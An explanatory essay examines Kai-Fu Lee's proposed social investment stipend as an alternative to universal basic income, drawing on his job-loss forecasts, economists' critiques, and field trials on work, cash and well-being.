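# Kai-Fu Lee's social investment stipend as an alternative to universal basic income

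## What Lee proposed and the job losses he expected

The social investment stipend is a proposed government salary for people who spend their time on care work, community service or education. Kai-Fu Lee proposed it in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) as a response to the job losses he expected from artificial intelligence. Lee is a computer scientist who did early work on speech recognition and later became president of Google China. He also funds and builds AI, as chair of the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures and head of the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

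Lee proposed the stipend as an alternative to universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to every citizen or every adult, with no test of need and no duty in return. A guaranteed minimum income goes only to people with low incomes and brings them up to a fixed floor. The stipend has a participation requirement, meaning that people must do an approved activity to receive it. A bank teller who lost her job to software would receive UBI, just as she would have while employed. She would receive a guaranteed minimum income if her income fell below the floor, and the stipend if she looked after her father, led an after-school program or enrolled in a course.

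### How many jobs, and how soon

Lee wrote in the book, as quoted in SF Magazine's review, that within 15 years AI would "technically" be able to replace around 40 to 50 percent of jobs in the United States. The word "technically" limits the claim to what machines could do. Employers may keep people on because the machine is too expensive or customers dislike it, and workers who lose their jobs may find others. Lee expected lower unemployment, around 20 to 25 percent, according to Robert Atkinson, a technology-policy analyst who reviewed the book for the New York Journal of Books. The two figures are easy to confuse. SF Magazine compares the 40 to 50 percent with the 24.9 percent unemployment of 1933 and concludes that Lee foresaw something twice as bad as the Great Depression, whereas by Atkinson's account Lee expected unemployment roughly as high as it was then.

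Lee (2018) explained the reasoning behind his forecast most clearly in *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, an essay adapted from the book for the Wall Street Journal. He wrote that AI's advantage lies in finding faint patterns in large amounts of data. A mortgage officer looks at a credit score, an income and an age, while an algorithm weighs thousands of minor variables and predicts default more accurately. Lee therefore expected AI to take over repetitive jobs with little human contact, such as insurance adjusting, entirely. Repetitive but social jobs, such as a bartender's or a doctor's, would lose many of their core tasks but keep the part that involves people. He thought that work that depends on creativity, strategy or sociability was safe for the time being.

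Lee expected AI to concentrate wealth among a few people. A company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data, until one firm takes most of the profit in its market. He also expected pay to be unequal among the jobs that survived. Chief executives and home care nurses both do work that AI cannot easily do, but the nurses would compete with many people who had lost other jobs, so their pay would stay low. This partly explains why he wanted a public salary for care work.

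Lee has made several different predictions about job losses. In a 2017 essay for The WorldPost, a partnership of the Berggruen Institute and The Washington Post, he wrote that by his own estimate roughly half of all jobs would disappear in the next decade (*What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*). In a Chinese version of the essay, he attributed a similar figure, for the United States alone, to an Oxford University study. When his book came out, he said in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, that about half of the world's jobs were in danger, and that whether they would go in 15, 20 or 30 years was "debatable". The 2017 prediction will almost certainly prove wrong, since it runs only to 2027 and nothing like half of all jobs has gone. The book's prediction runs to 2033 and is about what AI will be able to do, so employment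 figures alone cannot refute it.

### The economists' objections

Atkinson thought both of the book's numbers were too high. He wrote, without naming any studies, that most legitimate ones estimated that AI would replace 10 to 25 percent of jobs and that the resulting unemployment would be below 8 percent. He also accused Lee of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that a job lost to a machine is lost for good. Atkinson argued that a company automates only if it saves money, and that the savings go into lower prices or higher wages. Consumers then spend that money, and other businesses hire people to meet the new demand. He pointed to 200 years in which rising productivity had not reduced the number of jobs.

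The economist Dean Baker (2026) made a similar historical argument more recently in *On the Money*. He wrote that US productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, which led to rapid wage growth without mass unemployment. Baker credited institutions and laws that promoted equality, a condition missing from Atkinson's account.

Lee accepted that technology can increase the total amount of work. In the Journal essay, he acknowledged that the steam engine and electrification had created more jobs than they destroyed, partly because factories broke one craftsman's work into simpler tasks for dozens of people. He told IEEE Spectrum that he would expect the same of AI given enough time, but that earlier revolutions took a century or longer and this one would take about a generation. Three years later, for PBS's *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2021), he said he could not tell whether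 jobs would vanish faster than new ones appeared. At the Economic Club of New York in February 2024, he was open to the optimistic view over 30 to 50 years, but expected the old jobs to go quickly and the new ones to come slowly.

So the two men disagree mainly about the transition. The fallacy charge doesn't apply to most of Lee's argument, but it does apply to his step from replaceable jobs to mass unemployment. That step required an estimate of how fast new work would appear, and Lee admitted he could not give a firm one. Atkinson's mechanism explains why consumers will have money to spend, but not whether they will spend it on things made by people rather than machines, or whether the teller who lost her job can do the new one.

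Atkinson also disputed Lee's claim that AI would concentrate wealth. He argued that if automation let owners keep the gains, the rate of business profit would have risen, yet it had barely changed over half a century in which productivity more than doubled. He credited competition, which forces firms to pass savings on, and expected it to do the same in transport, health care and finance. This record is weaker evidence against Lee than it looks, because most of that half century came before the data-rich firms Lee had in mind. Lee, however, described a mechanism without measuring it. The dispute matters for the stipend because Lee meant to pay for it out of concentrated AI wealth. If Atkinson is right, there will be less of that wealth to tax and also less need to tax it.

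In *Review of AI Superpowers*, Preston McAfee, a former chief economist of Yahoo and Microsoft, liked the book but doubted its view of employment. He wrote that most technologies replace some human work, and that people have no shortage of things they would like done. In his view, a technology's effect on wages depends on how much skill it requires of the remaining workers. A bulldozer replaces hundreds of people using shovels but needs a driver more skilled than any of them, so it tends to push wages up. The cotton gin needed a less skilled worker than the ones it replaced, which pushes wages down. McAfee thought it too early to be certain but expected AI to resemble the bulldozer, because the systems Lee described were each good at a single narrow task and would serve as tools for experts. He also expected slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences. He added that Lee defended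 the book's claims "primarily with anecdotes", though long experience supported a few of them.

The remark about anecdotes is fair, because Lee's forecast gave different dates in different places. The bulldozer argument is weaker now than when it was made. McAfee took its premise, that AI is narrow, from Lee, who in 2018 believed that general intelligence might be centuries away. In 2024 Lee told an audience in New York that he had been wrong to think five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed before a single model could teach itself from the world's text. A system that works across many fields can still be a tool for experts, but it is no longer so narrow that it has to be one.

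### The forecast in 2026

In 2019 Lee predicted that AI could displace about 40 percent of jobs worldwide within 15 years, a figure separate from the book's estimate for the United States. On December 2, 2026, he said that 40 percent "would be a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had advanced faster than he predicted. He said this in a recorded interview for a Fortune conference in Macau, which Ganglani (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*. He gave no new figure for job losses, so the statement is best read as describing a change in his expectations.

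Lee has also changed his view of which tasks are most at risk. He now includes analytical work, brainstorming and strategy, though in 2018 he gave strategy as an example of safe work. He has considered care work safe throughout.

Employment data for 2026 show a much smaller effect than either of Lee's 2018 numbers, mostly among the young. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total headcount showed no discernible drop. This pattern is consistent with firms hiring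 fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff. It could be the first stage of what Lee predicted, or the effect may not grow much larger.

Ganglani cites projections from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, that partly support both Atkinson and Lee. McKinsey expects the US economy to displace roughly 36 million jobs and create about 41 million by 2035, which is close to what Atkinson would predict. It also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only around one in seven displaced workers will have a smooth path to a new job. The economy could therefore gain five million jobs overall and still leave a great many people in the position that worried Lee. That is enough to make a case for supporting displaced workers, even without 20 percent unemployment, but not for rewriting the social contract, which is how Lee described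 the stipend.

### From "conditional" basic income to a salary

Lee's proposal began as a form of welfare. His June 2017 opinion piece for The New York Times, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, called for "a conditional universal basic income". The government would pay people in financial need if they either showed an effort to train for employable skills or committed to a certain number of hours of voluntary work. He called such work "service jobs of love" and gave as examples taking an older person to the doctor, mentoring at an orphanage and sponsoring a member of Alcoholics Anonymous. Despite its name, the proposal had more in common with existing benefits that require claimants to train or volunteer than with a universal basic income, which is usually paid to everyone without conditions.

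In his WorldPost essay from the same year, Lee was more hesitant about paying for activity. He said governments should "Absolutely not" give everyone $10,000, because he thought most displaced workers would not know which occupations would last and so could not use the money to prepare for them. His alternative had five parts. The first was a guarantee that nobody would go without food, shelter or basic health care. Others were to expand creative jobs, expand jobs built on human contact, and change the belief that a person's worth comes from hard work. He raised payment only when discussing volunteering, where he wrote that society "should also consider compensating people who volunteer".

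By September 2018 that suggestion had become the center of the plan. The book first discussed three remedies then popular in Silicon Valley: reducing working hours, retraining workers and redistributing income. SF Magazine reports that Lee called them "technical fixes" and judged the first two important but unable to cope with the change in the long run. In the Times piece he noted that creative and planning work, which AI did badly, is hard to teach to people who have lost routine jobs. Jobs that depend on social skills are easier to teach, he added, but their number is limited: "How many bartenders does a society really need?" He told IEEE Spectrum that many people would retrain for the wrong job and lose that one too. He said less about shorter hours, which in 2017 he treated only as a welcome side effect. His forecast suggests why they would not be enough, since sharing out the remaining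 work helps only while enough of it remains.

Redistribution he accepted, but not in the form of UBI, which the Journal essay compared to a painkiller. In its place he proposed what he called "a respectable government salary" for three kinds of activity:

- Care work, which could include parenting or homeschooling young children, assisting aging parents, or helping a friend with a mental or physical disability to live a full life.
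- Community service, along the lines of what nonprofit and volunteer groups do now, such as leading after-school programs, guiding tours at parks or recording the memories of older residents.
- Education, from professional training for jobs in an AI economy to classes that turn a hobby into a career.

The essay differs considerably from the 2017 proposal, starting with its omission of the test of financial need. The payment is now a salary instead of welfare, a change of wording that fits Lee's stated aim of bringing "ambition, pride and dignity" to such work. Most important, unpaid care within the family now counts, whereas all the volunteers in the Times piece were helping people outside their own households. A mother at home with a toddler would qualify for what she already does, so the stipend would cover a very large number of people whom AI has not displaced. Yet Lee described the range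 of choices as wide enough for "all workers who have been displaced by AI", and left unclear whether the payment was for them or for anyone who does the work.

The participation requirement separates the plan from UBI. Lee did not want it to dictate how people live. Sociable people could choose care work, ambitious people could take technical training, and others could serve their communities. In a longer Chinese text of *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, Lee rejected any command-and-control system that would force people into a narrow set of activities. He added environmental restoration to the examples of service, along with the work of volunteers he had seen in Taiwan. The scheme's Chinese name translates as "social contribution salary", which describes it better than the English name. He defended the requirement as a way to recognize that society as a whole had produced the new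 abundance. He acknowledged that many difficult questions remained, and that the urgency of the plan and the means to pay for it would depend on how AI affected the economy.

Lee also did not rule out an unconditional payment. "Some form of guaranteed income may indeed be necessary," he wrote in the same essay, objecting only to stopping there. He did not say whether the stipend would replace a guaranteed income or add to it.

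### Lee's position since 2018

Two years later, Lee gave priority to retraining, which his book had treated as insufficient. *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch*, his 2020 New York Times essay, proposed a new set of three Rs: relearn, recalibrate and renaissance. Workers in endangered jobs would learn new skills, and employers would redesign jobs so that AI handled the routine part and people did the rest. The time saved would allow creative work to flourish. Lee wanted governments to subsidize vocational courses "rather than blindly pursuing broad-brush economic measures like universal basic income". The essay still called for a new social contract, redistribution on a huge scale, and better pay in nursing and similar jobs, but it did not propose a salary for unpaid care.

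The same program appears in *AI 2041* (Lee and Chen, 2021), which pairs short stories about the future by the novelist Chen Qiufan with commentaries by Lee. In the story "The Job Savior", according to Hernandez's *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, the United States adopts UBI and soon repeals it after widespread depression and drug addiction, and displaced workers end up in fake jobs in a virtual world. Lee's commentary repeats the three Rs, often word for word. It mentions Canada's tradition of volunteering and care for elders in China as elements of a future social contract, but doesn't propose paying people for either.

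Another story in the book, Chen's *Dreaming Of Plentitude*, comes much closer to the stipend. It imagines an Australia that gives every citizen who opts in a monthly allowance for basic needs and awards a separate credit, called Moola, for caring for others and for community work. A wristband calculates the credit from recorded speech and the satisfaction of the person helped. Some young people bribe the people they help and stage conversations to raise their scores, and Aboriginal participants earn credit more slowly than average. A government spokesman in the story calls the program a "social investment". Unlike Lee's 2018 plan, the program does not require care or community work in return for the allowance; such work earns standing and an advantage in job applications. Lee said at the Economic Club of New York that the book's ideas about a replacement for money "probably will not work"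 and that he had offered them as a "straw man" so that others would think of better ones.

Lee has at times been milder about basic income than he was in the 2018 essay. In an interview about *AI 2041* that NAB Amplify excerpted, he said displaced people need a combination of subsistence, which might be some form of UBI, with training and help in finding a new beginning. In 2020 he held up Amazon's program of paying for employees' degrees as a model, but by 2024 he had grown more doubtful about training. He thought four years of retraining was too slow, and too expensive for most companies, and suggested that employers spend about six months preparing people for other work before laying them off.

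In 2026 Lee still recommended both work built on human relationships and financial support for displaced workers, but he no longer linked the two. In August, at the launch of a new book at Peking University, he advised people to move toward such work, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026). His examples were nurses, teachers and tour guides, all ordinary paid jobs. In the December interview he proposed that governments tax the wealth AI creates and direct it to displaced workers, and he worried that poor countries would have no AI fortunes to tax. Fortune's report doesn't mention anything workers would have to do in return.

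The word "stipend" does not appear in either report, the 2020 essay, or the published extract from the *AI 2041* commentary. This is only weak evidence that Lee has given up the idea, because he does not disown it in any of these sources, and a short interview about jobs and management is unlikely to cover the details of a plan from 2018. The tax he now favors could fund either a stipend or an unconditional benefit, and he has not said which he would choose.

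## Whether paid activity gives people something that cash does not

Lee attached an activity to the payment because of what he thinks people lose when they lose a job. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Most people get more from a job than money. They see it as their contribution to the world and measure themselves by it.
2. AI will take over a large share of those jobs.
3. A cash payment makes up for the lost wage but does nothing for the lost sense of worth.
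4. Caring for people and serving a community can restore that sense of worth, and AI will not take over this work, because only people can love.

Lee told IEEE Spectrum that some people living on government money would happily retire early, but he expected many others to become depressed, which he thought could lead to suicide and substance abuse. He gave the same reason for opposing UBI that month in a WBUR radio interview, *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?*, saying "eternal social welfare" would not leave people in a good state. These were predictions about people who still had their jobs, so testing them requires other evidence.

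For the claim about love to hold, the person giving care must get something from giving it, and Lee writes that people feel fulfilled when they help someone in need. The person receiving care must also want it from a human, or there will be little demand for human carers. Neither point has much to do with education, which the stipend would also pay for. A displaced accountant may find a furniture-making course absorbing for reasons unrelated to love.

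### Lee's illness

Lee reached this view after doctors diagnosed him with stage-four lymphoma in September 2013. Until then he had put work before everything else. As president of Google China, he got up at 2 a.m. and again at 5 to answer emails. In 1991 he planned to leave his wife while she was in labor so that he could finish a presentation, according to Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*, but his daughter was born early, so he did not have to choose. When he learned that he might have only months to live, he regretted having spent so little time with the people he loved. The cancer went into remission. He moved closer to his mother, and when his grown children came home he began taking two or three weeks off instead of two or three days.

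In *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, Lee wrote that an AI tool might diagnose illness far more accurately than a doctor, but that no patient wants a machine to tell them their odds of dying. He imagined a "doctor of love" who would have time to listen, visit patients at home and tell them that Lee had survived the same lymphoma. He also imagined an "elderly companion" who would take aging parents to the doctor when their children could not. He thought such jobs could replace many, perhaps all, of those lost to automation. The essay does not mention a government salary.

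Lee's recovery is weak evidence for the stipend. He found meaning by working less and spending the time with his family, which he could afford to do. Nobody paid him to visit his mother or checked that he had, so in that respect he was more like someone with a generous basic income than someone on a stipend. He also kept his company and, as he told IEEE Spectrum, still worked hard, so he never went through the loss he feared for others.

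### Whether the argument is consistent

Lee also believes that people are wrong to measure themselves by their work. In his WorldPost essay, he blamed the Industrial Revolution for this norm, and at Asia Society he said that it had "brainwashed" everyone. Yet his stipend depends on approved activity, and he called it a salary. If people are wrong to measure themselves by their work, paying them a salary for being useful seems to prolong the mistake.

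The best way to reconcile the two is to read the stipend as a transitional measure. In the WBUR interview, Lee asked whether people really want work to be their main source of meaning, and imagined that in 30, 50 or 80 years everyone might work part-time and some might not need to work at all. But he conceded that "we can't change what people already believe". People who have measured themselves by their jobs for decades will not stop when the jobs disappear. The stipend would give them something enough like a job to preserve their self-respect, while steering them toward the relationships Lee considers more important. This reading also fits his WorldPost essay, where he wanted people to judge a job partly by what it adds to society and to stop looking down on service work.

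Even so, a transitional stipend should eventually give way to a payment without conditions, and Lee did not say when. It is also unclear why someone who no longer measures herself by work, such as a contented early retiree, should have to do an approved activity. The stipend might even strengthen the belief that people should measure themselves by paid work, since a mother would learn to value her care because someone pays for it, just as she once valued her job.

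### Work compared with cash in a refugee camp

The most direct test of whether cash can replace what people get from work took place in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 149 camp blocks, with five participants in each, to one of three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a short weekly survey. One group also had a job walking around the block four times a day and marking on picture sheets what fifteen neighbors were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average.

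| Group | People | Weekly payment | Effect on well-being index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | (baseline for comparison) |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.06, not statistically significant |
| Work | 415 | 450 taka on average | +0.21 |

The index combines standardized measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. The researchers estimated that the money was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume in a week. Cash raised life satisfaction, but work improved the overall index far more. Workers were ten percentage points less likely than the control group to be depressed.

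When the eight weeks ended, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work. About 70 percent were willing to do it without pay. About 55 percent of all the workers still preferred unpaid work when they could instead earn 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, for answering a brief survey. In the abstract of the published version, Hussam and colleagues put the share who would forgo cash at 66 percent.

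These results support Lee's claim that paid activity can give people something that cash does not, but they give less support to his explanation. The work was clerical, and Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the benefit came from company or from serving the community. The clearest difference was in how valuable people felt to their families, which was 0.17 standard deviations higher in the work group than in the cash group. Almost all of this difference came from men. Cash alone lowered men's view of their standing in the family, whereas women rated themselves higher with either work or cash. The benefit may therefore depend on the belief that a man should earn his family's living, which is close to the belief Lee thinks people would be better off without.

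Hussam and colleagues call their trial a proof of concept and warn against extending it to other settings. The camps do, however, resemble the future Lee feared in that few people there have jobs. Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment, and only 11 percent of the sample had worked in the previous month. A job still improved people's state of mind there. But only five people took part in each block of about 200 adults. They may have gained standing from having a job when few of their neighbors did, and a national stipend could not give everyone that advantage.

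### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In a well-known study of unemployment in the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues examined Marienthal, an Austrian settlement where most residents had lost their jobs when the only factory closed. Jahoda later argued that people need structured time, contact beyond their own circle, a shared purpose, a recognized place in society and regular activity. Employment usually provides all of these along with the wage.

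Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated a job guarantee in Marienthal, a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one but cannot find one. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered the guarantee to residents who had been out of work for nine months or more. After about eight weeks of training, participants took a subsidized job with a private employer or joined a new social enterprise. They earned at least the collectively agreed minimum wage, around €1,500 a month. Residents could refuse a job without losing their benefits.

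Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had begun work, they surveyed both groups. On an index of Jahoda's five benefits and financial strain, running from 0 to 1, the early group averaged 0.675 and the later group 0.568. The early group also scored about 0.15 higher on well-being. They found no significant difference in depression, anxiety or perceived social status. Being in the early group raised the chance of having a job by only about 50 percentage points, so they estimated that holding a job had roughly twice these effects. The survey compared only 21 people in one group with 22 in the other.

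In 2022, participants rated their social status 0.13 higher than long-term unemployed people in similar towns did. Most of that gap already existed in early 2021 among people still waiting for their jobs, so the prospect of work may have been enough to raise their status. Only about 30 percent of those contacted in the comparison towns answered the 2022 survey, which makes this evidence weaker than the randomized comparison.

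The trial cannot separate the effect of work from that of money, because average income rose from €888 to €1,280 a month and nobody received the same increase in cash without the work. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the money explains such large effects, because cash payments elsewhere have had little effect on well-being. In their figures, relief from financial strain improved by 0.20, the most of any part of the index, while the other five parts rose by an average of about 0.09. By this rough check, most of the total improvement came from those five parts, which include recognition and activity, although extra money can help with those too, for instance by paying for an evening out. Collective purpose, the part closest to Lee's idea of service, rose by only 0.06, which could be due to chance.

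We can also learn less from this program than from the refugee camps about a society with widespread joblessness. Unemployment in the area was about 5 percent, so most of the participants' neighbors had work. In the village in Jahoda's original study, joblessness was widespread. One woman who had lost her factory job said she wanted it back, and "not only for the money". Her neighbors were also out of work, but that had not made idleness bearable. However, the village was very poor, and the researchers had no comparison group, so they could not separate the effects of poverty from those of idleness.

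### Parents, volunteers and students

Neither trial paid people to bring up their own children, and the evidence applies least well to this activity. A parent already at home would receive more income without changing what she does all day, so she is closer to the Rohingya cash group than to the workers. Official recognition might add something, but Hussam and colleagues presented the cash as payment for answering surveys, and it still did little for well-being. They also found that workers felt worse with each day since their last shift, which suggests that doing the work mattered more than being called an employee. The case is stronger for a displaced worker who starts caring for his father, though he would be working at home without colleagues and so would miss some of the contact that Jahoda considered important.

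Community service is closer to what the trials tested. One Marienthal participant, aged 60, had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. The program employed him to archive the settlement's history with the local museum, much like Lee's example of recording older residents' memories. Other participants looked after children or helped elderly people with daily life.

There is less evidence about study. When Kasy and Lehner ran their first survey, the later group had just begun training, and its members scored almost the same on the index of Jahoda's benefits as unemployed people in the comparison towns. We can infer little from this about a longer course, but it doesn't support the idea that enrolling is enough to provide those benefits.

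Paying volunteers could also weaken their motivation, an effect economists call crowding out. Someone who helps for free may come to see the activity as a job once paid, and do less of it or stop when the payments end. Most of the Rohingya workers were willing to continue without pay after eight weeks of wages, which is mildly reassuring. But they had not been volunteers before, and they had few other ways to fill their time. A retired teacher who already runs an after-school club might react differently to a salary. To find out, researchers would need to pay some existing volunteers and not others, then compare their hours during the payments and afterward.

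### Whether AI can meet emotional needs

Lee now counts strategy and brainstorming among the tasks most at risk, so his argument depends much more on love than it did in 2018, when he told IEEE Spectrum that people could also "conceptualize, strategize, create". Ganglani reports that Lee named one other human advantage in December 2026, which is that AI cannot be held accountable for what it does.

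The claim that AI cannot love may mean that it has no feelings, or that people will not accept comfort from it. Experiments with users can test only the second, and their results are mixed. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People rated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written them, even though all the messages were generated in the same way. The difference was largest for messages that emphasized emotional sharing and care, which Lee regards as uniquely human.

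AI does better when people judge the words themselves. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes an experiment that compared chatbot and physician replies to patients and varied what readers believed about the source. Readers rated the chatbot's replies about half a standard deviation higher for empathy than the physicians' replies. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies that they attributed to a physician.

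In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), by Wenger and colleagues, participants picked a human or an AI to respond to an emotional situation and then rated the reply. They chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox*, but those who chose AI rated its replies as more empathic and felt more heard. Part of that difference may reflect who chooses AI, since participants rated only the source they had picked. Participants did prefer humans overall, but they chose AI about four times in ten. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's confident statement at Asia Society that elderly people "want other people", though these were not studies of the elderly.

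One recent experiment found that people did not rate advice lower when it was labelled as AI-written. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice higher than human advice on overall quality and on most kinds of empathy, whatever the label said. But about 31 percent of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so the label may not have registered with many of them.

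These experiments mostly concern short written replies, which are a small part of looking after someone. Evidence on daily life is more favorable to Lee. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person (Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 404 Media). For most of them, AI had not replaced friends. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to turn to it.

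An experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who took the longer break were slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break some asked other people for help instead. AI can therefore reduce human contact by giving people fewer reasons to ask each other for help, even when it offers no companionship. This supports Lee's concern about human connection, even if he is wrong about how well AI can comfort people.

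The reason people prefer human empathy may also matter for the stipend. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people value empathy because they use it to judge how close someone is to them and how committed that person will be in future. Empathy is less informative when it takes little effort or is automated or outsourced. The paper is about AI, but people could have similar doubts about a visitor who needs the hours to qualify for a salary. Patients value kindness from paid nurses, so a wage need not spoil the relationship, though an elderly man might still wonder whether his visitor would come without it.

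## Should the payment depend on a contribution?

Even if activity gives people something that cash does not, a government could pay everyone and let them find the activity themselves. Lee therefore needs separate reasons for making the payment conditional, which he gave as objections to UBI in his 2017 and 2018 essays.

### Lee's objections to UBI

Lee thought UBI suited the technology founders who promoted it better than the workers they wanted to help. In his WorldPost essay, he wrote that a successful entrepreneur with skills and a network might use a modest income to build the next technology empire, but a displaced worker with outdated skills, living where other jobs are also disappearing, almost certainly could not. His example was a truck driver who once worked on an assembly line and will soon have to learn yet another trade. Cash might help such a worker get a new job, but most people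 cannot tell which occupations will last, so AI would probably soon take that job too.

People might use a UBI to train for occupations that later disappear. This is a good objection to UBI as a way of getting people back into work, but a weaker reason to prefer the stipend, which would also pay for such training. Officials could approve only promising courses, but experts also misjudge which work is safe, as Lee did when he counted strategy as safe. The objection does favor paying for care and community service, since elderly people need help whatever happens to the job market.

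Lee also feared that UBI would let the industry treat the problem as solved. In the Journal essay, he called UBI a "magic wand" with which founders could wish away the complications of human psychology and go back to making products and money. He attributed their interest in it to a real sense of responsibility mixed with fear of public anger. He called UBI an "economic painkiller" because it would relieve the loss of income but address nothing else.

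Ava Liu, a fellow at Harvard Law School, makes a fuller version of this criticism in *Beyond Redistribution*. Liu points out that companies choose what to automate. Retailers, for example, introduced self-checkout to cut labor costs by shifting work to customers, not because the technology was better. UBI makes such choices look inevitable and leaves the state to pay for the consequences, which may encourage firms to automate more aggressively. Liu accepts that UBI could help displaced workers. Most of the criticism also applies to the stipend, since Lee too would raise the money after the jobs had gone and let companies choose which jobs to automate. Liu would act earlier, by giving workers a say through unions and employee ownership.

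Lee's remaining objection to UBI is moral. He contrasted the stipend with the "laissez-faire individualism" of UBI and wanted people to use the abundance they had produced together to recommit to one another. On this view, a healthy adult who takes an income from the community owes it something in return. Many taxpayers agree, and they may be more willing to support a woman who looks after her father than a neighbor who does nothing.

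### The case for paying everyone

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gave the best-known reply to the moral objection in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He argued that people are free only if they have both the legal right and the means to do what they might want to do. A basic income provides some of those means to everyone, including a surfer who prefers not to work. Van Parijs denied that the surfer is simply living off other people. Good jobs are scarce, so people who hold them have an advantage that others also want. A tax on that advantage can pay for everyone's basic income, and the surfer leaves a job for somebody else.

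If Lee's forecast is right, this argument becomes stronger, because jobs will be scarcer and machines will do more of the work that supports the surfer. Lee's premise that society as a whole created the wealth could also support an unconditional payment as well as his stipend, since everyone may have a claim to a share without doing anything more. A shareholder in an AI company would collect dividends without having to lead an after-school program, so the obligation to serve would fall mainly on people who own little.

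The argument works less well for care work, which is not scarce in the way jobs are. Somebody has to look after the old and the very young, and a person who could help but goes surfing leaves more for others to do. Pérez‐Muñoz, in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, argues on similar grounds that a conditional payment could do more than UBI to address unmet social needs, because UBI relies on what recipients choose to do.

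Supporters of UBI also value it as protection against bad work. In an interview with Radical Philosophy (2021), the economist Guy Standing said that the growth of the "precariat", his name for workers with insecure jobs and incomes, made some system of guaranteed income the only way forward. A warehouse worker can turn down a dangerous shift if she has an income that does not depend on her employer. The stipend would give her some of this freedom, since it would support her if she left to take a course or look after a parent. But it would not support her if she left to rest, and she would lose it if she quit her service because the charity supervising her treated her badly.

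UBI also reaches unpaid carers without their having to prove anything, and no official has to judge what counts as useful. Such judgments could be awkward under Lee's categories. He would pay for a class that turns a hobby into a career, but presumably not for the hobby itself. But UBI pays carers no more than anyone else, although caring leaves them less time to earn, and it doesn't give their work the recognition Lee wanted.

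A further objection is that service required for an income is no longer voluntary. Lee's 2017 proposal was open to this objection because people could qualify by committing to hours of "voluntarism", as reported at the time by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international organization that promotes research and debate on basic income. A year later Lee called the payment a salary, which removes the contradiction, since people expect work such as nursing to be paid. But a nurse usually has a contract and can move to another hospital, and the Journal essay mentions no such rights for people on the stipend.

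The seriousness of this objection depends on whether the stipend would supplement or replace the guaranteed income that Lee conceded might be necessary. If everyone also received an unconditional income, people could refuse to serve and still eat, which would mostly resolve the dispute with BIEN. If the stipend were the only support available, the participation requirement would effectively force anyone without savings to serve.

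### What people did with $1,000 a month

The largest American study of unconditional cash partly tests both cases. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said in 2016 that he wanted to fund it. According to CBS News, he asked whether people given free money would "sit around and play video games" or create new things. The research organization OpenResearch ran the study in 19 counties of Texas and Illinois. Its 3,000 participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low or moderate household incomes, averaging about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

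*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced employment by 3.9 percentage points and work by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar received, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a smaller fall in employment, about 2 points. This is close to Vivalt and colleagues' estimate from surveys alone, but their preferred estimate also uses state payroll records. Employment rose in both groups as the pandemic eased, reaching 72 percent among recipients and 74 percent in the control group.

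They used most of the time they gained for leisure. On average they spent no more time on childcare, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even a small increase. They didn't earn more degrees either. In the last year they were 14 percent more likely than the control group to report having pursued education or job training, according to OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study*. But Vivalt and colleagues found almost no rise in enrollment in formal college programs that year, so much of this training may have been short or informal.

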